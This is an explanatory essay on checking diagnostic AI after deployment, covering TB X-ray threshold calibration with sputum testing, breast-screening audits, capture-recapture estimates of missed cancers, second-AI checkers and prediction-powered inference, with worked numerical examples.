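WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the decision. The guideline group considered independent evaluations of three products, each with its threshold set to catch 90% of the people who had TB according to laboratory tests. It then compared their specificity with that of human readers in the same studies, so laboratory tests were the standard for both the software and the readers. The ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference. It also noted that the readers in these studies might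 be better than the general practitioners who read films in many clinics. The main drawback the group recorded was that the software can't detect lung diseases other than TB.

For TB, a laboratory test is a better check than a second reading of the X-ray, because some people with the disease have X-rays that look normal. In a survey in rural South Africa, expert radiologists read 19 of 99 confirmed cases as normal (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond overall accuracy*). Almost 80% of the people with confirmed TB had no symptoms, so waiting for them to return with symptoms would also be slow.

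Yet screening programmes rarely test the people whom the software clears. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, analysed 52,835 people screened in Uganda. The software gave 43,886 of them (83%) a score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the programme did not ask this group for sputum. Among the rest, it found 382 people with a positive test. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had to assume how many people in the untested group would have tested positive. If it was 0.1%, there were about 44:

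382 ÷ (382 + 44) = 89.7%

If it was 0.3%, there were about 132:

382 ÷ (382 + 132) = 74.3%

Sung and colleagues' own estimates of sensitivity, from a slightly smaller group, are 89.9% if 0.1% of the untested people had TB and 74.5% if 0.3% did. Specificity is about 84% under both assumptions. A difference of two people per 1,000 in the untested group therefore changes estimated sensitivity by about 15 percentage points. The 0.1% assumption has some support from a Ugandan study that tested everyone, and 0.3% is the estimated national prevalence.

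Testing a random sample of the untested group could have narrowed this down. With 5,000 sputum tests, the programme would expect 5 positives if the true rate was 0.1% and 15 if it was 0.3%. If it treated ten or more positives as evidence of the higher rate, it would reach that conclusion 3% of the time when the true rate was 0.1% and 93% of the time when it was 0.3%. But the programme obtained 7,219 valid test results in total, so the sample would have increased its testing by about 70% and found perhaps five people with TB.

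Other researchers have used statistics to make up for missing test results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* used images from a national survey in Kenya, where only 14.5% of participants had a sputum test, and applied a latent class model to estimate the software's accuracy for everyone. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated prevalence of TB in a Lesotho survey ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysis handled people without test results.

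### How a local threshold study tests the people below the line

In *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), WHO tells programmes to calibrate the threshold locally before they rely on it, because the same score can mean different things in different places. A programme takes X-rays of a group of local people, records the software's scores and collects sputum for laboratory testing. An online tool then calculates each possible threshold's sensitivity, specificity, number of missed cases and cost of follow-up tests, and the programme picks the threshold it can afford.

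The result depends on whether people with low scores also gave sputum. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends a pilot that tests every participant without applying a threshold. Chen and colleagues accept either this or testing a random sample of the people below the threshold, provided the analysis weights the sample correctly.

An invented pilot shows what the weighting does. Suppose that 5,000 people have X-rays, and 1,000 score above a provisional threshold. All of these give sputum, and 40 have TB. Of the 4,000 below the threshold, the programme picks 800 at random, and 2 of them have TB. Each person in the sample stands for five people, so the programme should count 10 missed cases:

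unweighted sensitivity = 40 ÷ (40 + 2) = 95%

weighted sensitivity = 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%

Without the weights, the programme would greatly overestimate how safe the software is. Even the weighted figure is rough, because it is based on two cases. Through chance alone, the true sensitivity could be anywhere between about 53% and 97%.

Many programmes do less than the full WHO study. Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis (TB), lists four strategies for choosing a threshold, from the simplest, "set and forget", to the most thorough, the WHO study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate approach in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The team set the first threshold at 25 out of 100 so that the software would refer about the same share of people for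 sputum tests as the radiologists had, around 35%. Two weeks later it was referring 37.5%, more than the laboratory could handle, so they raised the threshold to 28. After eight months they raised it again, to 32, because only 7 of the 473 people tested with scores of 28 to 31 had TB.

Using a threshold score to decide who gave sputum was a sensible way to ration tests, but people below it were tested only if they had symptoms. An earlier national survey had found that 26% of people with TB in the Philippines had no symptoms. The team calculated that raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would miss 7 (2%) of the 340 known cases with scores of 28 or more. This calculation leaves out everyone with TB whom the software was already missing. After each increase, the programme also stopped testing most people in the newly excluded score range, so it could no longer tell whether TB was becoming more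 common among them. One staff member wanted the power to test people below the threshold but added that "it uses resources, so maybe not".

### The limits of sputum

A sputum test can miss TB as well. Chen and colleagues report that in a study of people who lived with TB patients, one routine test found only 7 of 23 cases. The researchers found the others through more intensive sampling and follow-up. In the Uganda programme, about 10% of people asked for sputum didn't provide any.

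A test that misses many TB cases can still detect drift. If it always finds 30% of the TB among cleared people, the number of positives will still double when the AI's misses double, though the programme will need more tests to notice. False positives could do more harm. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy person in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 cleared people would produce five false positives, as many as the total expected in Uganda on the lower assumption. Such a test would still be far easier to work with than the radiologist auditor imagined earlier, who wrongly flagged 40 healthy exams per 1,000.

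A calibration also goes out of date when the software changes. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of Lunit's TB software, in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. A programme would notice this change because the laboratory would receive too many samples. An update that lowered the scores would reduce the laboratory's work while more people with TB went home with a normal result, and only testing people the software had cleared could show how many.

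WHO therefore asks programmes to keep monitoring after calibration, and its advice includes both laboratory confirmation and agreement with human readers. The 2021 guide lists, among several possible arrangements, one in which a person rereads every abnormal film and 10% of the normal ones. Rereading is a weaker check for TB than laboratory testing, because radiologists read many TB cases as normal. But a person can also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart, which neither TB software nor a sputum test will find. A programme that promises people a TB result therefore needs laboratory confirmation, and it also needs a human reader if it lets them believe their lungs are healthy.

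### Controlling what the software may read

IDx-DR, the American device that examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, relies on strict limits on its use, listed in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The patient must be an adult who has never been diagnosed with the disease, and the clinic must supply two photographs of sufficient resolution. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. The manufacturer compensates the clinic for damages caused by a wrong result if the clinic followed the label.

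These rules reduce the risk of drift by stopping a clinic from gradually using the device on new kinds of patient or worse photographs, but none of them tests whether an eye the device cleared was healthy. A clinic could follow every rule while a software fault made the device overlook early disease in sharp photographs. Like an incident report, the promise of compensation has an effect only after somebody has noticed the harm and traced it to the device. To measure the miss rate, a specialist would have to examine a random sample of the patients the device cleared.

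### When a test can take the reader's place

| Exam and check | Reference | Delay | Cleared exams it covers | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, registry match | Biopsy | Two to three years for a full count | All, if the cancer surfaces | Diagnose the tissue; review old mammograms to explain a rise |
| Chest X-rays, later care | CT, return visits, lung cancer diagnoses, incident reports | Hours to years | Patients who need more care, or all patients for lung cancer alone | Decide whom to scan; judge whether the film was wrong |
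| Chest X-rays, Behold.ai audit | One radiologist's reading | About four hours | All | Read every cleared film |
| TB films, routine screening | Sputum test | Days | None in Uganda; people with symptoms in Manila | Collect and test sputum |
| TB films, calibration study | Sputum test | Days | All participants or a random sample | Collect and test sputum |

A sputum test can replace the human reader in a TB calibration study because the software checks only for TB, the test checks for TB without using the image, and healthy people can take it without harm. The programme can therefore test a random sample of people who were cleared, rather than wait for them to fall ill. Breast screening programmes can't do this because their test is a biopsy, which would harm healthy people, so they have to wait for missed cancers to become apparent.

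General chest X-rays don't meet the first condition. The closest equivalent to a sputum test would be a same-day CT scan for a random sample of cleared patients. At the Birmingham rate of significant misses, a hospital would have to scan about 7,200 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and nearly all of them would be exposed to radiation without benefiting. The scans would also find many small nodules that no X-ray could have shown, and each would need a decision about follow-up. A radiologist's reading is less accurate than CT, but it takes seconds or minutes, harms nobody and covers everything visible on the film.

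Where a good test exists, it can replace the human reader as the check only if somebody pays to use it on people with normal results. The Ugandan programme did not pay for this.

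## Can several imperfect sources together replace a single ground truth?

Software alarms, radiologists and cancer registries fail in different ways, so a programme can use each to correct the others, as long as they don't all miss the same cancers.

### After a scanner upgrade

In the earlier example, a hospital that screens a tenth of the programme's 100,000 women installs a new scanner, and the AI's miss rate there rises fivefold, to 2.8 per 1,000 cleared exams. The random 5% audit would probably not reveal the increase within a year.

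In a layered scheme, software compares the hospital's recent AI scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they have shifted. Kelly and colleagues found such a shift when they ran Google's AI at 12 sites, and the AI's threshold needed recalibrating. Venugopal and colleagues (2026) recommend following an alarm with a root cause analysis to find out whether the AI has got worse or something has gone wrong with the images it receives.

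Radiologists then look for missed cancers. The hospital stops letting the AI clear exams but keeps recording which ones it would have cleared, about 530 a month. After nearly four months, two radiologists have each read the same 2,000 such exams. They would find 1.1 cancers on average at the usual miss rate and 5.5 at the higher one. If the programme treats four or more cancers as proof of a fault, it has an 80% chance of confirming a fault that causes the higher rate and a 3% chance of a false alarm. During the investigation, a radiologist reads every woman's exam, so nobody is put at risk by it.

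Further tests correct the reviewers' false alarms. An auditor with the accuracy assumed earlier would flag about 80 healthy exams among the 2,000. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers from a pool of five decided which flagged women to recall. An MRI scan could settle some of the remaining doubts without a biopsy. *AI MRI Triage Catches Missed Breast Cancers* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI selected women for an additional MRI. An audit couldn't let the AI being audited choose whom to scan, because it has already given the cleared exams low scores.

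A registry match two to three years later shows which women developed cancer after both the AI and the reviewers had cleared their exams. The programme can therefore use it to check the reviewers as well as the AI, as Kelly and colleagues did with 39 months of follow-up. But only about four interval cancers a year would follow the 3,180 exams in the 5% audit, so the programme would need many years of data to measure how often its reviewers miss cancer.

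### What all the layers can miss

Dolin and colleagues propose a monitoring scheme that tests the AI's accuracy only after a test of the data has found a significant change. This saves work, but some faults leave the data looking normal. If the new scanner makes a few tumours resemble ordinary tissue, the overall mix of scores hardly changes, so nobody starts a review. The programme should therefore keep auditing random cases even when the data test finds no significant change.

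Several imperfect sources can all miss the same faint, slow-growing tumour. Healthcare in Europe describes a strategy in which AI reads alone the 38% of exams on which it is most certain. One woman had carcinoma in situ, visible as calcium deposits. The AI gave her exam a low score and its reading was classed as certain, and one of the two radiologists also scored the breast as normal. Reviewers who began with the AI's least certain exams would not have reached hers. If such a tumour caused no symptoms before the next screen, it would not appear in the registry either.

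A clerical error can also make several checks fail at once. The auditors' sample and the registry match both rely on the hospital's list of cleared exams, so if an exam is missing from that list, both will miss it.

### Estimating the cancers that nobody found

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see, can also estimate how many cancers two ways of reading mammograms have both missed. Ecologists catch some fish in a pond, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half of the fish in the pond.

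AITIC is well suited to it because both strategies assessed the same women. Double reading found 198 cancers, the AI strategy found 228, and 174 were common to both. The AI strategy therefore found 174 of the 198 cancers that double reading found, or 88%. If it also found 88% of all the cancers, then

total cancers = 198 × 228 ÷ 174 = 259

The trial knew of 252, so about 7 remain that neither strategy found. Chance alone would allow anything from about 1 to 14.

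The calculation assumes that the two strategies are independent, so that a cancer missed by double reading is no more likely than any other to be missed by the AI strategy. This is doubtful because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. Suppose there are 200 easy cancers, of which each strategy finds 95%, and 80 hard ones, of which each finds 30%. Each strategy finds 214 cancers, and both find about 188 of the same ones. The formula estimates a total of 244 cancers instead of 280. It therefore estimates that both strategies missed only 4 cancers, when they missed about 40.

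Independence is especially hard to defend in AITIC because radiologists worked in both strategies. They all worked in one screening unit, so they probably shared some training and habits. A tumour that looked harmless to them could be missed in both strategies, whatever score the AI gave it.

The trial's own counts can't reveal how strong the dependence was. Let ψ be the number of times higher the odds of detection by the AI strategy are for a cancer that double reading found than for one it missed. Then

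unseen cancers = ψ × 24 × 54 ÷ 174

where 24 and 54 are the cancers that only double reading and only the AI strategy found. If ψ is 1, the strategies are independent and 7 cancers are unseen. If ψ is 4, the number is 30.

Other programmes give a rough idea of which is nearer the truth. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which double reading detected 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers, close to the 73.8% in MASAI. If double reading detected a similar share in Córdoba, there were 268 to 283 cancers in total, including 16 to 31 that both strategies missed. But those percentages count interval cancers as missed, including tumours that nobody could have seen on the mammogram. The number of visible cancers that both strategies missed is probably above 7 and could be well below 31.

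An auditor needs to know how many of the unseen cancers were in cleared exams. If all 7 were, the AI's miss rate would be 0.93 per 1,000, not 0.55. The two human readers provide a separate estimate. According to ScreenPoint Medical, both had noticed the cancer in only 1 of the 11 missed cases. If they split the other 10 evenly, each found 6 of the 11, and the formula gives 6 × 6 ÷ 1 = 36 cancers in cleared exams. A version adapted to small counts adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end:

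7 × 7 ÷ 2 − 1 = 23.5

Both results are very rough because they depend on a single shared case, but they suggest the true miss rate could be more than double 0.55 per 1,000. OncoDaily describes most of the 11 cancers as subtle, so both readers may have missed other subtle cancers.

A programme can't simply use an audit and a registry as the two catches in a capture-recapture estimate, because when an audit finds a cancer, the woman has treatment and the tumour never surfaces as an interval cancer. Instead, two auditors would have to read the same cleared exams without seeing each other's results.

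### Reading everything for some of the women

A programme could keep full double reading at a few hospitals, called sentinel sites, instead of rereading a small sample of exams from every hospital. The AI would score every exam at these sites, but radiologists would read them all regardless of its result. At a sentinel site that screens 10,000 women a year, they would read about 6,360 exams that the AI would have cleared elsewhere. With an alarm set at eight missed cancers, the site would have a 40% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate within a year, compared with 28% for the 5% audit. The readers would also see cancer at its usual prevalence and would not know which exams the AI considered normal.

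The second reader alone catches a much larger share of the cancers on the exams that matter to the audit than on an ordinary list, which is a reason not to save effort by using one reader at these sites. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) studied 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Only the second reader noticed 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 9%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. On AITIC's cleared exams, a single reader would have missed about 45% of the 11 cancers.

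Data from a sentinel site cannot show the effect of a scanner upgrade at another hospital. To cover every hospital, the programme could instead choose women at random for full human reading, by reserving a random tenth of its clinic days. EDITH already assigns whole clinic days to different ways of reading. This would take the same reading effort as the sentinel site and have the same chance of detecting a general doubling.

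The randomly chosen women would also make the registry more useful. If cancer registration improved, the interval cancer count would rise in both groups, so the programme wouldn't mistake the improvement for a decline in the AI. But a tenth of the programme would have only about 18 interval cancers a year. The ratio of the two groups' rates would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so one year's comparison could detect only a very large difference.

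One ethical objection to assigning women to human reading is that they might get worse care for the sake of monitoring, since AITIC's AI strategy found more cancers than double reading. This is a good objection if their radiologists work entirely without AI. But the AI strategy's gain came from supporting radiologists, not from leaving exams unread, so the programme could give these women's radiologists the same support and have them read the low-risk exams as well. The radiologists would record their own reading before seeing the AI's result. These women would then lose no cancer detection, though some would have unnecessary tests.

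The other 90% might reasonably ask why nobody reads their low-risk exams. The programme would have to answer that it considers AI clearance safe enough for everyone and uses the random group to check whether that remains true. Clearance would be harder to defend without this check.

### A second AI as the checker

A programme could have a second AI from another manufacturer score all 63,600 cleared exams and send the most suspicious 5% to radiologists, instead of choosing exams at random. If this 5% included half of the first AI's misses, radiologists would find about 18 cancers in a normal year and 35 in a year when the miss rate doubled. With an alarm set at 26 cancers, the programme would have a 95% chance of detecting the doubling and a 3% chance of a false alarm. With the same number of readings, the random audit would have a 28% chance of detecting the doubling.

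This works only if the second AI detects the new misses. Two products may have learned from the same public mammogram collections, or from labels based on radiologists' reports, and so miss similar tumours. They also receive images from the same scanner. If each product misses 5% of cancers, both will miss 0.25% of cancers if their errors are independent, but the full 5% if their errors coincide completely, which would make the second AI useless as a check.

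Before buying a checker, a hospital should measure this overlap on old exams with known outcomes. An archive the size of the one in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* would help. The researchers ran two AI models on 129,385 Norwegian exams, including 739 with screen-detected cancers and 208 followed by interval cancers. The same data could show how many of these cancers both models scored as low-risk. The Sacramento comparison of two products included only 25 cancers, too few for a reliable answer.

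Giving the checker different information, such as a woman's earlier mammograms, might reduce the overlap, since the first AI may have scored only the latest one. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams in which adding earlier exams did not significantly change an AI's overall accuracy. But the AI could miss different cancers while its overall accuracy stayed the same, so the idea is still worth testing directly.

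### When AI checks the radiologist

The roles can also be reversed, with a radiologist clearing the exam and AI checking it. France's breast screening programme already works much like this. A radiologist reads each mammogram and sends those that look normal for a second reading, according to Santé publique France's *Evaluation of the Breast Cancer Screening Program*. Santé publique France's *National performance indicators for the breast cancer screening program* attributes to the second reading only 3 of every 100 cancers detected at first screens in 2017–2018 and 5.3 of every 100 at later ones.

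Tourasse and colleagues, whose study Yao and Chae discuss, studied whether AI could take over most of this second reading. MedPath's *Evaluation of the Potential Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Solution* describes how the researchers ran software called MammoScreen on 55,589 old mammograms from six centres, all of which a first radiologist had called normal or benign. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the AI rated 76.6% of them low-risk. The company blog RT Medical gives interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 low-risk exams and 2.16 per 1,000 of the others. Those rates imply the approximate counts in the last row.

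| | AI called low-risk | AI did not call low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 42,600 | 13,000 |
| Cancers found after the second reading | 1 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 20 | 28 |

(Murphy credits the AI with the 183 recalls that led to the 12 cancers in the middle row. One of the 12 was in the low-risk group, so the second radiologists probably made the recalls.)

A programme that relied on the second radiologists would conclude that the AI had missed one cancer in 42,600 exams. Follow-up found about 20 more cancers in women whose mammograms had been cleared by two radiologists and the AI. Many of these tumours may have been new or invisible at the time, but the second reading couldn't have shown how many there were. Agreement among several readers of the same image is therefore poor evidence that a woman has no cancer.

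The French arrangement limits the harm if the AI fails, because one radiologist still reads every exam. If the AI rated everything low-risk, the programme would miss the 12 cancers found by the second reading, about 0.2 per 1,000 exams. If the AI in Córdoba's strategy failed the same way, no radiologist would read any of the exams with cancer. But the French arrangement would reduce readings by less, from about 111,200 to 68,600 on these 55,589 exams, or 38%, compared with 63.6% in AITIC. A registry entry copied by Syfrah describes a French trial that applies the method to current patients. A radiologist reads each mammogram first, and no one rereads those that the AI then rates negative or of low suspicion.

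AI can also serve as an extra check after two radiologists have read an exam. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the ScreenTrustCAD study, exams with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them. This finds some of what the radiologists missed but doesn't reduce the number of exams they have to read.

### A few trusted labels and many machine labels

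Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that lets a hospital use machine labels without assuming that they are right. A second AI labels every cleared exam as diseased (1) or healthy (0), and the hospital finds the true answer for a small random sample. Then

miss rate = average machine label in all cleared exams + average of (true answer − machine label) in the sample

Suppose a second AI labels 10.8% of 10,000 cleared chest films abnormal. In a random sample of 500 of those 10,000 films, it labels 54 abnormal, but a trusted panel finds only 38. The correction is (38 − 54) ÷ 500, or −3.2 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate is 7.6%. The estimate is right on average even if the AI's labels are badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. But the sample must be random and its reference labels must be correct. If a panel of radiologists supplies those labels, the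 estimate includes the panel's errors.

With many machine labels, weighted optimally, the method reduces the number of trusted answers needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the machine's labels and the truth. Under the Danish definition of any abnormality, 7.7% of cleared films are abnormal. At that rate, a second AI with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give a ρ² of 0.42, so the hospital would need about 80 trusted answers instead of 140.

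The method hardly helps for mammograms. If a second AI flagged 5% of cleared exams, including half of the missed cancers, the squared correlation (ρ²) between its flags and missed cancers would be only 0.002, because almost all the flags would be false alarms. The programme would need only about 50 fewer rereads out of 20,000. With 3,180 trusted answers, using the simple formula without weighting would raise the standard error of the programme's estimate from 0.4 to 3.9 per 1,000.

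The same second AI greatly improved the audit when it chose which exams to reread, but radiologists never saw the cancers that both AIs had missed. Prediction-powered inference accounts for those cancers only through the random sample, which contains as few cancers as before. Dolin and colleagues include surrogate labelling, which uses other information in place of the truth, among the ways to manage with fewer true labels, but for rare cancers a programme still needs nearly as many.

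### What the designs cost

MASAI's researchers assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, according to MedImaging. At that speed, using AI to clear mammograms on the Córdoba pattern would save the programme of 100,000 women about 2,500 hours of reading a year. The table shows how many hours each check would add back, excluding consensus meetings and further tests.

| Design | Reading hours | Delay | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
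|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% audit | 127 a year | Months for a collapse, years for a doubling | Severe failures anywhere | Most doublings in the first year; local faults |
| Software alarm, then 2,000 exams | 80 per alarm | Up to four months after the alarm | Faults that change the AI's scores | Faults that leave the scores alone |
| Sentinel site, 10,000 women | 254 a year | Often over a year for a doubling | General faults; faults at the site | Faults elsewhere |
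| Random tenth of clinic days | 254 a year | Often over a year for a doubling | General faults at any hospital | Small or local faults |
| Second AI, top 5% | 127 a year | Usually within a year for a doubling | Misses that the second AI notices | Misses that both AIs share |
| Radiologist first, AI second | About 1,000 a year | None for what the radiologist sees | Cancers visible to the first reader | Cancers that both overlook |
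| Registry match with review of old exams | 14 a year | Two to three years | Cancers that cause symptoms | Slow tumours; unrecorded cases |

Prediction-powered inference has no row because it needs the same trusted readings as the audit behind it.

The programme could run the random audit, the second AI and the registry match together for about 270 hours a year, roughly a tenth of what AI clearance saves. Rereading 20,000 randomly chosen exams would take 800 hours. The combination would probably detect a doubling within a year if the second AI could find half of the misses. If both AIs missed the same tumours, the programme would depend on the random audit and the registry.
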